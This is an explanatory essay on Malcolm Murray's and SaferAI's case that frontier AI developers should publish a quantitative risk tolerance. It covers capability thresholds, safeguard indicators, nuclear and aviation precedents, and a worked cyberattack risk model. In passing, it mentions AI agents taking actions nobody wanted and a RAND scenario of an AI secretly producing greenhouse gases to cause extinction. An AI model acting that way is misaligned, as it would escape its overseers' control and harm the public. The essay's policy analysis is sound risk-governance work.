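# Malcolm Murray on risk tolerance and thresholds for frontier AI developers

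## Why Murray wants the accepted level of risk stated

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, publish policies on how they will limit severe risks. Most of these policies list abilities that would call for stronger safeguards if a model acquired them. A risk tolerance is instead the most risk that a developer or regulator will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm over a period. An example is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a model helps cause an attack with more than a hundred deaths. Malcolm Murray, a specialist in risk management, argues that the companies measure what their models can do but neglect the risk that follows from it. He and several groups of co-authors have also asked the companies to state how much risk they accept.

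Murray came to AI from corporate risk management. According to TRENDS Group's profile *Malcolm Murray*, he was a managing vice president at Gartner, a technology research company, where he headed research on corporate risk and internal auditing. He then became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit founded in Oxford. Good Judgment's 2026 interview *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* gives his current post as research lead at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* still listed him there that July. Murray scored in the top 2% in a large forecasting tournament whose best performers are called "superforecasters".

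### How a framework uses capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy began as a pilot that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that legislators increasingly write these documents into reporting requirements. A vague promise in a framework is therefore no longer a problem only for the company's critics.

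A framework relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls this an if-then commitment and the ability a tripwire. A company picks an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding a person with little training through making a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that ability during training, before release and after release. METR (2025) describes a scheme in which, if a model reaches the threshold, the company must have security ready to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and restrictions ready to keep users from using the dangerous ability. If these protections are not ready, the company halts its plans to deploy.

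No step in this sequence requires anyone to write down a probability. METR defines the policies' purpose as keeping risk at an acceptable level, but it also notes that there is no consensus on what that level is.

### Capability and risk

In a 2026 essay for the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily, Murray criticises AI companies for treating a model's capabilities as though they were its risk, which he compares to mistaking the map for the territory. He divides risk management into five components and compares the companies' practice with them. He concludes that the companies test capabilities and apply preset safeguards, but do little to identify risks, to model how harm would come about, or to govern the process.

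Two models with the same score on a test of hacking ability can differ in risk, possibly by a great deal. Suppose one company gives access only to security researchers whose identity it has checked, while another lets anyone download its model. Criminals would have little chance of using the first model and a strong motive to use the second. The damage they could do would also depend on how quickly their targets repair known weaknesses.

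Murray's essay *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, published a year earlier (2025) in the magazine AI Frontiers, explains how such errors arise. He suggests that AI engineers tend to start from the technology instead of the risk, so they do not build full scenarios of how harm would occur. They may underestimate the likelihood of harm if they ignore why a malicious person would want to cause it, or overestimate its impact and expect it too soon if they ignore the friction that slows any change in society. He therefore worries that safeguards can end up out of proportion to the risk or unrelated to it, and not only that tests make models look safe. He proposes borrowing practices from finance, cybersecurity and other fields.

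Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had evidently given some thought to routes to harm. When Murray and five co-authors recommended risk modelling to a US government agency in 2024, the only literature they cited for it came from these three companies. The complaint is about how far the companies took this work, and whether it determined which safeguards they chose.

Murray does not ask for a numerical risk tolerance in either essay. A company could meet every criticism in them by searching for risks more widely, modelling them properly and giving someone the authority to object, without publishing a figure for the risk it accepts. It would soon have to decide, however, what to compare its risk estimates with.

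### Where the demand for a number comes from

The demand comes from work that Murray signed with others or that his organisation published. The earliest document is *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), which six GovAI researchers, with Murray as first author, sent in May 2024 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's draft covered capabilities and risks together in one recommended action on "go/no-go" deployment decisions. The six asked NIST to give each its own, more prominent entry. A capability threshold would specify the level of ability at which a developer pauses. A risk threshold, also called a risk tolerance, would specify which levels of risk are acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only under certain conditions.

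Murray and his co-authors also asked developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of key events and use the estimates in decisions such as whether to release a model. They accepted semi-quantitative estimates, which would allow bands such as "low" and "high", and did not specify that a risk threshold must be a number. They observed that many developers had no established risk tolerance. These comments are the closest Murray comes, as a lead author, to demanding that developers state the level of risk they accept. He told readers of his Substack newsletter about the comments in June 2024. No other title in the newsletter up to May 2025 concerns risk tolerance, though one post proposes an index of key risk indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for the level of risk.

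*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a SaferAI post that was online by 18 October 2024, explicitly recommends that AI developers define a quantitative risk tolerance, and puts this first among its recommendations to them. The forum LessWrong lists the post among those of Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's managing director, and the text uses "we" throughout. The post gives Murray's address for comments on the research plan. This fits the account on Manifund, a funding platform, that Murray led SaferAI's work on quantitative risk assessment while Papadatos worked on its company ratings. The argument is best credited to SaferAI, with Murray in charge of the research meant to make the recommendation workable.

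Murray also co-wrote later papers that repeat the demand. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which lists Murray last of six authors, proposes that developers set a tolerance first and derive their thresholds from it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo with fifteen authors including Murray, proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires.

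In the Good Judgment interview, Murray describes Delphi studies he has run, in which experts estimate a probability, write down their reasons, read one another's and revise their estimates. These studies estimate how large a risk is. His co-authored work recommends that companies publish a different figure, the level of risk they accept.

### The tolerance inside a threshold

SaferAI wants companies to publish their accepted level of risk because they already have one. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI claims that a company that defines a capability threshold implicitly picks a quantitative risk tolerance, whether it realises this or not. Its evidence is a conversation about ASL-3 that SaferAI staff say they encountered quite often. ASL-3 is one of the "AI safety levels" in Anthropic's framework. It corresponded to a certain degree of dangerous capability and came with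 a set of safeguards.

One person thinks ASL-3 is too dangerous. When asked why, they cite a particular route to harm that could kill more than a million people and is "quite likely" even with the safeguards in place. A second person disagrees and puts the probability at about 5%. When asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, because nobody could get it much lower and the risk of inaction is at least as high.

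The two began by disputing whether some safeguards were adequate, but it turns out they also disagree about whether a company may accept a 5% chance of more than a million deaths. A better test of the model might change the estimate from 5% to 3% or 8%, but no test could show that 5% is too much. SaferAI argues that publishing a threshold without its reasoning hides this disagreement about acceptable risk and leaves outsiders nothing to challenge.

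The dialogue also never states the period that the percentage covers. A 5% chance every year comes to about 40% over ten years, while a 5% chance over ten years is only about 0.5% a year. The first speaker never puts a number on "quite likely" and might mean 5%, in which case the two agreed on the odds from the start. SaferAI's own definition creates another problem, because it expresses a tolerance as the product of probability and severity. A 5% chance of a million deaths, a 0.005% chance of a billion deaths and the certainty of 50,000 deaths all have an expected toll of 50,000. Hardly anyone would regard these as the same risk, which is a good reason to state probability and severity separately.

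SaferAI suspects that some developers already make such estimates privately but don't publish them because numbers seem unserious. If so, they probably rely on too few experts and scenarios, and competition gives them an incentive to guess low. SaferAI cites no documents to support this suspicion. Its case for regulation is stronger, because a regulator can set a tolerance once, whereas capability thresholds and their safeguards need revision as the technology changes.

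### Does a threshold commit a company to a number?

Any model released just below a threshold has some probability of causing a given harm, so the company that releases it runs a risk of some size. SaferAI's claim is stronger, because a tolerance is a risk that someone has decided to accept, and a company can run a risk without having estimated it.

Two directors could approve the same threshold while disagreeing about both how much risk it leaves and how much is acceptable. One might believe that it leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster and would refuse at 1%, while the other believes that it leaves 5% and would tolerate 10%. The framework they sign contains neither limit, so an outsider can infer only that each director's estimate is below that director's limit, and learns almost nothing about either number.

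The second speaker in the dialogue accepts a 5% risk because it cannot go much lower and because doing nothing looks as dangerous. If someone then found a cheap safeguard that cut the risk to 1%, the same person might well reject 5%. The figure describes the best option available and shouldn't be read as a fixed limit. A company with separate thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks may likewise have accepted quite different levels of risk for each without comparing them.

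A threshold commits a company to a judgement that would fit many numbers, so SaferAI overstates its case when it speaks of an implicit quantitative tolerance. But SaferAI also quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 Opus model, which described the company's policy as using safeguards that bring risks to society "below acceptable levels". Anyone who says that must have some idea of the risk and the limit, so it is still fair to ask for both. The judgement may be honest without a figure, but nobody outside the company can check it. Stating a tolerance would commit the company to a limit that the threshold had left open.

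Stating the accepted level of risk might undo the agreement that made the frameworks attractive. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker remarks that much of the debate on AI policy comes down to how soon people expect transformative capabilities. If-then commitments suit such a debate because people who expect a dangerous ability next year and people who expect it in twenty can sign the same conditional promise. But the disagreement in SaferAI's dialogue is about what to accept once the ability has arrived. A shared conditional promise only postpones that disagreement until a model crosses the threshold, when the company will have the most to lose by stopping.

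Stating a number does not resolve an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risk from AI. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers can gather clever people to list plausible dangers, but the list will be incomplete in potentially fatal ways. SaferAI concedes in a later post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, that the first estimates will be imperfect, and it expects specific disagreements to improve them. Critics can dispute each step of a scenario that someone has written down, but this helps much less with scenarios nobody has thought of. If a company sets its limit at 1% and calculates 0.5% from the scenarios it has modelled, it has kept to its limit only if everything it left out adds less than another 0.5 percentage points.

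## Setting a risk tolerance, and what other industries do

Campos, Murray and colleagues describe two ways a company can state how much risk it accepts. For the long term, they prefer a limit on the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity over a given period, such as a year. For the short term, they suggest that the company describe a harmful event in words and put a number only on its probability, because nobody can yet express the severity of many AI harms in money or lives. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

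### What each form leaves out

The first form shares the weakness of SaferAI's definition, since very different risks can have the same product of probability and damage. A 10% chance of $1 billion in damage and a 0.01% chance of $1 trillion both come to an expected loss of $100 million. If these are annual figures, the smaller disaster is more likely than not to happen within seven years, but a large company could pay for it. No company could pay for the larger one, which will probably not happen in anyone's lifetime.

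The template Campos and colleagues offer for the first form avoids this problem because it limits the chance of a stated amount of damage, and so shows both numbers. Caputo and colleagues also show likelihood and severity separately, on the grid they use to sort systems into risk tiers. In their illustration, a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable at an 85% chance but unacceptable at 95%, and a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but unacceptable at 5%.

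The scenario form can be vague. "Damage critical infrastructure" could mean an hour's power cut in one town or a month's blackout across a country. The example also doesn't specify whether the 10% applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which suggests that it covers the whole industry, but a company can control only its own models. If ten companies each used up a 10% allowance and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 65%.

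Caputo and colleagues choose between numbers and scenarios according to the type of risk. They think numbers suit cyberattacks, because the field has mature methods, existing incident reports provide a baseline, and AI will probably enable minor attacks on weak systems before major attacks on strong ones. The outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary too much to estimate their severity well at present, and damage to fundamental rights may never be quantifiable. For such risks they recommend scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. Where scenarios don't work either, they use tiers of capability, a practice Murray criticises. They also want a safety margin at each boundary, so that measurement error does not put a dangerous system in too low a tier.

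### Nuclear power

The US government licensed nuclear reactors for years without saying how much risk it accepted. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that reactor designers should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but gave no figure. It could hardly have checked one, because no method existed for calculating the overall risk of an ordinary US power reactor until a 1975 study, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh.

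By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to consider numerical safety goals. The committee conceded that engineers would often have to rely mainly or entirely on judgement, but thought that numerical goals would give them a yardstick for that judgement.

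The committee's trial proposal of 1980 dealt with several of the difficulties that now face AI companies. For each risk, it set an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. The committee chose some of these numbers by comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, which it called a "risk aversion" coefficient, so an accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000.

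The NRC's own figures followed in 1983 and 1986. The table sets them beside the figure for civil aviation.

| Risk | Figure | Who set it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | NRC, 1983 | Design objective for a two-year trial; absent from the 1986 policy |
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, for people within a mile of the plant | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | NRC, 1986 | Goal |
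| Fatal cancer from a plant's operation, for people within ten miles | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes | NRC, 1986 | Goal |
| Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | NRC, 1986 | Guideline proposed for staff to examine |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | Less than 1 per billion flight hours | Federal Aviation Administration, as Campos and colleagues report | Acceptable frequency; legal force not stated |

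A nuclear plant does not have to meet any of the nuclear figures to get a licence. During the trial, the NRC barred its staff from using the goals in licensing. In 1986 it allowed them as one factor in a licensing decision, but never as the sole basis, and said they did not replace its regulations. The legal standard remained "adequate protection" of the public, which Congress had not defined. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, reminded the commissioners that their 1986 policy "was not a regulation", though it had influenced how the agency analysed proposed rules. Another NRC policy paper cites an instruction to use the goals generically and not for specific licensing decisions.

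The NRC staff went on using the core-melt figure of 1 in 10,000 as a subsidiary objective, now for damage to the reactor core. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, gave the commissioners the staff's views on making it a fundamental goal. People who cite nuclear power as a model for AI can easily miss that the figure is only a subsidiary objective. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they stay below it, which is stronger than the agency's own description. They also report that the British regulator relies less on such numbers. It asks operators to show that reducing risk further would cost disproportionately more than it was worth.

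### Civil aviation

Campos and colleagues use aviation as an example of a regulator, rather than a company, deciding how much risk is acceptable. They report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A catastrophic failure is one that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Campos and colleagues cite a 1988 FAA document but do not say whether the figure is a legal requirement or guidance for manufacturers.

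Aviation and nuclear power both state risk per unit of activity. If each of a hundred reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt per year, there would be one melt per century on average, and twice as many reactors would produce two. These rates are useful because one year of running a reactor is much like another. One AI model may have a thousand users in a year and another a billion, so a rate per model would mean little. A yearly limit for the whole industry is easier to understand, but somebody must divide it among the companies.

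### Murray's doubts about slow industries

Murray chose different fields as models when he wrote alone. In his April 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, he identifies four traits of AI risk that he thinks no other single field of risk management combines. AI risk changes quickly, because a new model can make earlier calculations obsolete within months. It usually involves an adversary, either a malicious user or an AI agent taking actions that nobody wanted. It is broad, ranging from harmful images to biological weapons. It also falls largely on society rather than on the company that built the model.

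Murray looks for a discipline that already copes with each trait. Banks assign every type of risk to a named person, and these people meet as a committee to discuss new threats, which helps them react quickly. Cybersecurity specialists use a method called FAIR, which examines the strength of the attacker and of the defences separately. Large enterprises, which face many unrelated risks, have internal and external auditors check their controls. Environmental assessors combine several kinds of harm, such as damage to health and to ecosystems, and give different weights to different kinds of evidence.

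All four techniques are ways to watch, measure or check an organisation's risks, not to decide how much risk to accept. Murray writes that nuclear power technology changes slowly and that such industries are "likely not the right place to look for applicable techniques". Two months before the essay, Campos and colleagues had recommended that AI developers apply principles similar to those of the nuclear and aviation industries' probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, engineers trace what could follow from an initial fault and work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Two months after the essay, Caputo and colleagues called quantitative estimates best practice in the same two industries. Murray co-authored both papers, so his published positions on nuclear methods are not fully consistent.

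Murray could consistently reject the nuclear industry's calculations and still want AI companies to copy its practice of declaring a goal. Rapid change and adversaries mainly make risk harder to measure. A new model, or a criminal group that changes its tactics, can make last year's estimate worthless without changing how many deaths a society is willing to risk. The breadth of possible harms calls for several limits, because no single unit covers both deaths and damage to public debate. Society bears the harm, which is a reason to want a limit set from outside the company.

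The history of nuclear regulation suggests that the two are harder to separate than this. Engineers had a method for calculating reactor risk before the NRC adopted goals, whereas AI companies would be adopting goals before they had such a method. Even with the method, the advisory committee doubted in 1980 that anyone could show with high confidence that the frequency of fuel melting was far below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, partly because of the possibility of sabotage. If an AI company adopted aviation's figure of one in a billion, nobody could check whether the company had met it.

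A limit can still serve as a benchmark while risk estimates are poor, as it did for the NRC. But Campos and colleagues want a company to halt development if its safeguards cannot keep risk within the tolerance, so its estimates would have to be good enough to show whether the risk exceeds it.

Experts do not clearly favour such a strict rule. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024, most of them from a network run by the OECD. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, averaged 0.00. Support for examining the system further before deployment was much stronger, averaging 1.49.

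The same respondents mildly favoured basing AI risk thresholds on those of other industries (0.61), but agreed somewhat more strongly that one challenge is that those thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82). They agreed only moderately that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and about a third were neutral. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and its designers acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

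### Who should choose the level

In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan compare (nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation), government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet the standard. AI companies currently do both. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want each company to set its own publicly, consult widely, and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms.

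Caputo and colleagues likewise argue that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk society accepts. They acknowledge that companies know the technology best and are well placed to do much of the assessment. But a company that assesses its own product loses sales if the result is unfavourable, and they expect this commercial pressure to be worst for the most capable systems. Auditors and government mandates would reduce the pressure but not remove it, and the industry might also capture the auditors and regulators.

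The survey respondents also strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds by themselves (−1.43), and mildly opposed leaving it solely to governments (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They rejected an arrangement in which companies alone set thresholds for now and governments take over later (−1.03). That arrangement is close to the interim plan of Campos and colleagues, although their plan would require companies to consult others.

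Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of the central proposal in Murray's co-authored work, which is to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. They were neutral on it (−0.08), while other respondents leaned in favour (0.70). Murray did not work on the survey, but its lead author, Jonas Schuett, co-wrote both the risk tiers memo and Murray's comments to NIST. The survey is therefore not a fully independent check on their shared ideas, though several of its results are unfavourable to those ideas.

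Asking the public about risk tolerance is difficult. Caputo and colleagues suggest starting with surveys of the people affected and with "revealed preferences", the risks people already accept in daily life. The experts were neutral about revealed preferences (−0.02), and there is good reason for caution. Drivers accept the danger of the road in exchange for getting somewhere and can choose to stay at home, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that someone started with the help of an AI model. Schuett and colleagues also found less support for input from the general public (0.66) than from academics (1.43), and some respondents doubted that the public knows enough about the technology. Technical knowledge matters for estimating a risk, but much less for deciding whether a 1% chance of a given disaster is too high. A panel could leave the estimate to specialists and ask everyone whether the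 risk is acceptable.

### Whether benefits should raise the limit

One speaker in SaferAI's dialogue accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe partly because doing nothing seemed at least as dangerous. Caputo and colleagues agree in principle that benefits should count, because a process that considers only harms ignores what people lose when a company withholds a useful model. But they think benefits are even harder to measure than risks. Productivity gains spread through the economy, nobody can predict how much a particular system will help cure cancer, and it is unclear how to compare GDP growth with deaths in a terrorist attack. They recommend that risk tiers focus on harm until benefits can be measured better.

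Other industries narrow the comparison of risks and benefits to make it manageable. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its dangers for the same patients. The NRC's goals compare nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, so the benefit is the same on both sides. Its advisory committee also proposed in 1980 that plants spend up to $1 million to prevent one delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent one early death. By 1986 the committee was worried that such sums would dominate safety decisions, and the NRC left its cost-benefit criterion out of the final policy. Neither way of narrowing the comparison works for general-purpose AI, because the victims of an attack may never have used the model and no rival technology offers the same benefits at a known risk.

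Caputo and colleagues mention a possible procedure in which a developer or regulator first assigns a system to a tier and then asks whether its benefits justify releasing it even if the risk is high. If a company made this decision, it would defeat the purpose of a tolerance, because the company earns the revenue and can describe large benefits for almost any model. A regulator could instead weigh the expected benefits when it sets the limit, before any product is waiting for approval. That limit would sometimes block a model that turned out to be worth the risk, so the regulator would also need a public procedure for raising it.

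## Turning the tolerance into capability thresholds and safeguards

A company can test what its model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but no test can show directly whether the model stays within a tolerance such as $50 million a year of expected damage. The company therefore has to work out which test results correspond to that much damage. Campos and colleagues propose using two kinds of proxy: key risk indicators (KRIs) for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and key control indicators (KCIs) for how well safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests blocked.

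Each key risk indicator (KRI) threshold is paired with a key control indicator (KCI) threshold that the safeguards must meet if a model reaches the KRI threshold. Once a company has set its risk tolerance and KRI threshold, these determine the minimum KCI threshold that keeps risk within the tolerance. More generally, any two of the three quantities determine the third. In principle, a company could therefore accept a more capable model by strengthening its safeguards. Campos and colleagues think companies have little scope to do this in practice, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks.

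### Building the risk model

A risk model connects the test score to the damage by describing, step by step, how an AI model's ability could lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Analysts can't model every possible attack, so they pick representative scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. For a cyberattack scenario, they calculate the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

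The analyst has to break down the chance of success further, because an attacker may have to enter a network, gain wider access and avoid detection before doing any damage. The analyst takes these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, estimates the chance that an attacker who has completed one stage will complete the next, and multiplies the chances for all the stages together.

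The analyst first uses threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Hardly any data exist on how AI changes these factors, so the next estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists. The experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test task and every easier one. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws many random combinations of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

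Experts can all be wrong in the same direction. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger. Discussion among them may not correct this, because they have all read the same news.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a company accepts at most $50 million a year of added expected damage from one kind of cyberattack. Without its model, criminals attempt 40 such attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $100 million, so the expected damage is $40 million a year. With the model and no safeguards, criminals attempt 60 attacks a year and 3% succeed, so the expected damage is $180 million. The model therefore adds $140 million, and safeguards must remove at least $90 million of that, or about 64%, to meet the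 company's limit.

The same arithmetic gives the capability threshold. The tolerance allows total damage of $90 million, which 60 attacks would cause at a success rate of 1.5%. The company should set its threshold at the test score that experts associate with that success rate. A model that scores below the threshold needs no safeguards against this kind of attack, but the safeguard requirement rises quickly as scores go above it.

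| Success rate with the model | Expected damage per year | Added by the model | Share safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $90 million | $50 million | None |
| 2% | $120 million | $80 million | 37.5% |
| 3% | $180 million | $140 million | 64% |
| 6% | $360 million | $320 million | 84% |

The threshold also depends on the other estimates. If the model made attacks more successful but attracted no new attackers, there would still be 40 attempts, and damage would not reach the limit until the success rate was 2.25%. A company that tested only the model's hacking skill and ignored how many people would use it for attacks could set the wrong threshold.

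Blocking 64% of harmful requests may not remove 64% of the added damage, because an attacker can try again. If a filter blocks 90% of such requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. To find the right KCI, the company has to estimate how persistent attackers are and how much one successful request would help them. Caputo and colleagues write that attackers can currently remove or get round safeguards, so an extremely capable system might remain unacceptable whatever safeguards its maker adds.

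### False precision

The main objection to the whole procedure is that the estimates may be too uncertain to support a precise safeguard requirement. Suppose the experts can say only that the success rate with the model is between 2% and 6%. The required reduction in added damage could then be anywhere from 37.5% to 84%. A company that announces a requirement of 64% implies far more certainty than it has, and a company in a hurry to release can defend 37.5% with the same evidence.

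Real estimates have differed by more than this. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a preliminary exercise by Murray and his co-authors, linked scores on one hacking test, Cybench, to probabilities in a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applied the full method to nine cyberattack scenarios. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. It had ten factors and five levels of test difficulty, so each expert faced up to 50 sets of estimates per round.

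For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. By the end of the calculation, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

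In the invented example, a tenfold disagreement could mean that one group expects the model to add $140 million and the other $14 million. The company would need strong safeguards under the higher estimate and none under the lower one. Small errors can also build up to a difference of this size. Multiplying ten estimates that are each 20% too high gives a product about six times too high.

The average of the human estimates was also higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few very large ones pulled it up. A company could therefore be within its tolerance if it used a typical outcome but exceed it if it used expected damage, as the definition requires. The spread of outcomes widened as the hypothetical AI grew more capable, so the estimates were least certain for the models that matter most.

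At least one result looks like a product of the method. In the scenario of espionage by the most capable attackers, access to the best AI of October 2025 appeared to lower the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' estimates, which assumed that clumsy tools would hinder a skilled team. The estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The team calls its results illustrative and currently recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions.

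### Whether the number should decide

That advice is hard to reconcile with the rule Murray had endorsed with Campos and colleagues ten months earlier, that development halts when the numbers are unacceptable. The advice fits better with *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which recommends that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds.

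Their reason is that a company can measure a capability much more reliably than a risk. Risks are harder to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, and because companies know what their models can do but governments know more about who might attack. Koessler and colleagues also expect companies to exploit the uncertainty by producing low estimates. They suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of a scenario, since an assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the total towards a desired answer. For a biological attack, one might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it.

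In the invented example, the company would use the 1.5% calculation, along with expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, to choose a test score. When a later model reached that score, the company would add the safeguards without estimating the damage again. This makes the decision to add them quicker and harder to dispute, but the uncertainty remains in the choice of test score, and outsiders will see it only if the company publishes the calculation.

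Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company that wants to sell its product will often find such a reason. Their proposal allows for the unreliability of current estimates better than the halt rule does, but it gives up much of the protection against motivated reasoning that they list as an advantage of risk thresholds. Requiring the company to publish each exception and the reasons for it would restore some of that protection.

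Companies that do the calculation must also decide how many scenarios the tolerance covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launch regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If the invented $50 million had to cover nine kinds of cyberattack equally, each would get less than $6 million, so the capability threshold would fall.

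### What developers do

The if-then commitments in developers' frameworks already resemble KRI and KCI pairs. The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), once a model crosses a capability threshold, members ask whether the safeguards they have added make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further.

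Developers mostly answer without numbers. The forum describes their risk estimates as more qualitative than those of the nuclear industry, and says any figures often come from experts rather than historical data. In the frameworks it quotes, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A risk tolerance would define "sufficiently" in a way outsiders could check. But the companies can fairly reply that the check would not be worth much if the figure could be off by a factor of ten.

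### A sceptic, and the case for publishing poor estimates

A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal is more critical of calculations of catastrophic risk in general. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe. They urge readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. They criticize a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a cause because too few warheads exist, but accepted that AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The writers ask why an AI that could take over factories to heat the planet couldn't use them to make more warheads.

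They could find that weakness only because RAND had written its assumptions down. Their demand to examine the actual pathways to disaster is close to what Murray and his co-authors want from a risk model. The critics would have much less to examine in a framework that described its safeguards as "sufficient". So although the essay argues well against trusting the numbers, it gives little reason not to publish the models behind them.

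SaferAI answers the charge of false precision by pointing to nuclear power. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, it concedes that the nuclear industry's first risk estimates were poor. But producing them pushed experts to publish their methods and invite outside criticism, and the experts refined the estimates with regulators. SaferAI credits this process with a much better understanding of how reactors fail and much better safety measures.

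The comparison is encouraging, but nuclear engineers had two advantages. They could often start from records of how frequently components had failed, and studying a component didn't change how it failed. Criminals change their methods all the time. The Cl0p ransomware group, which Murray and colleagues mention, was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it, so an estimate based on its earlier methods would already need revising.

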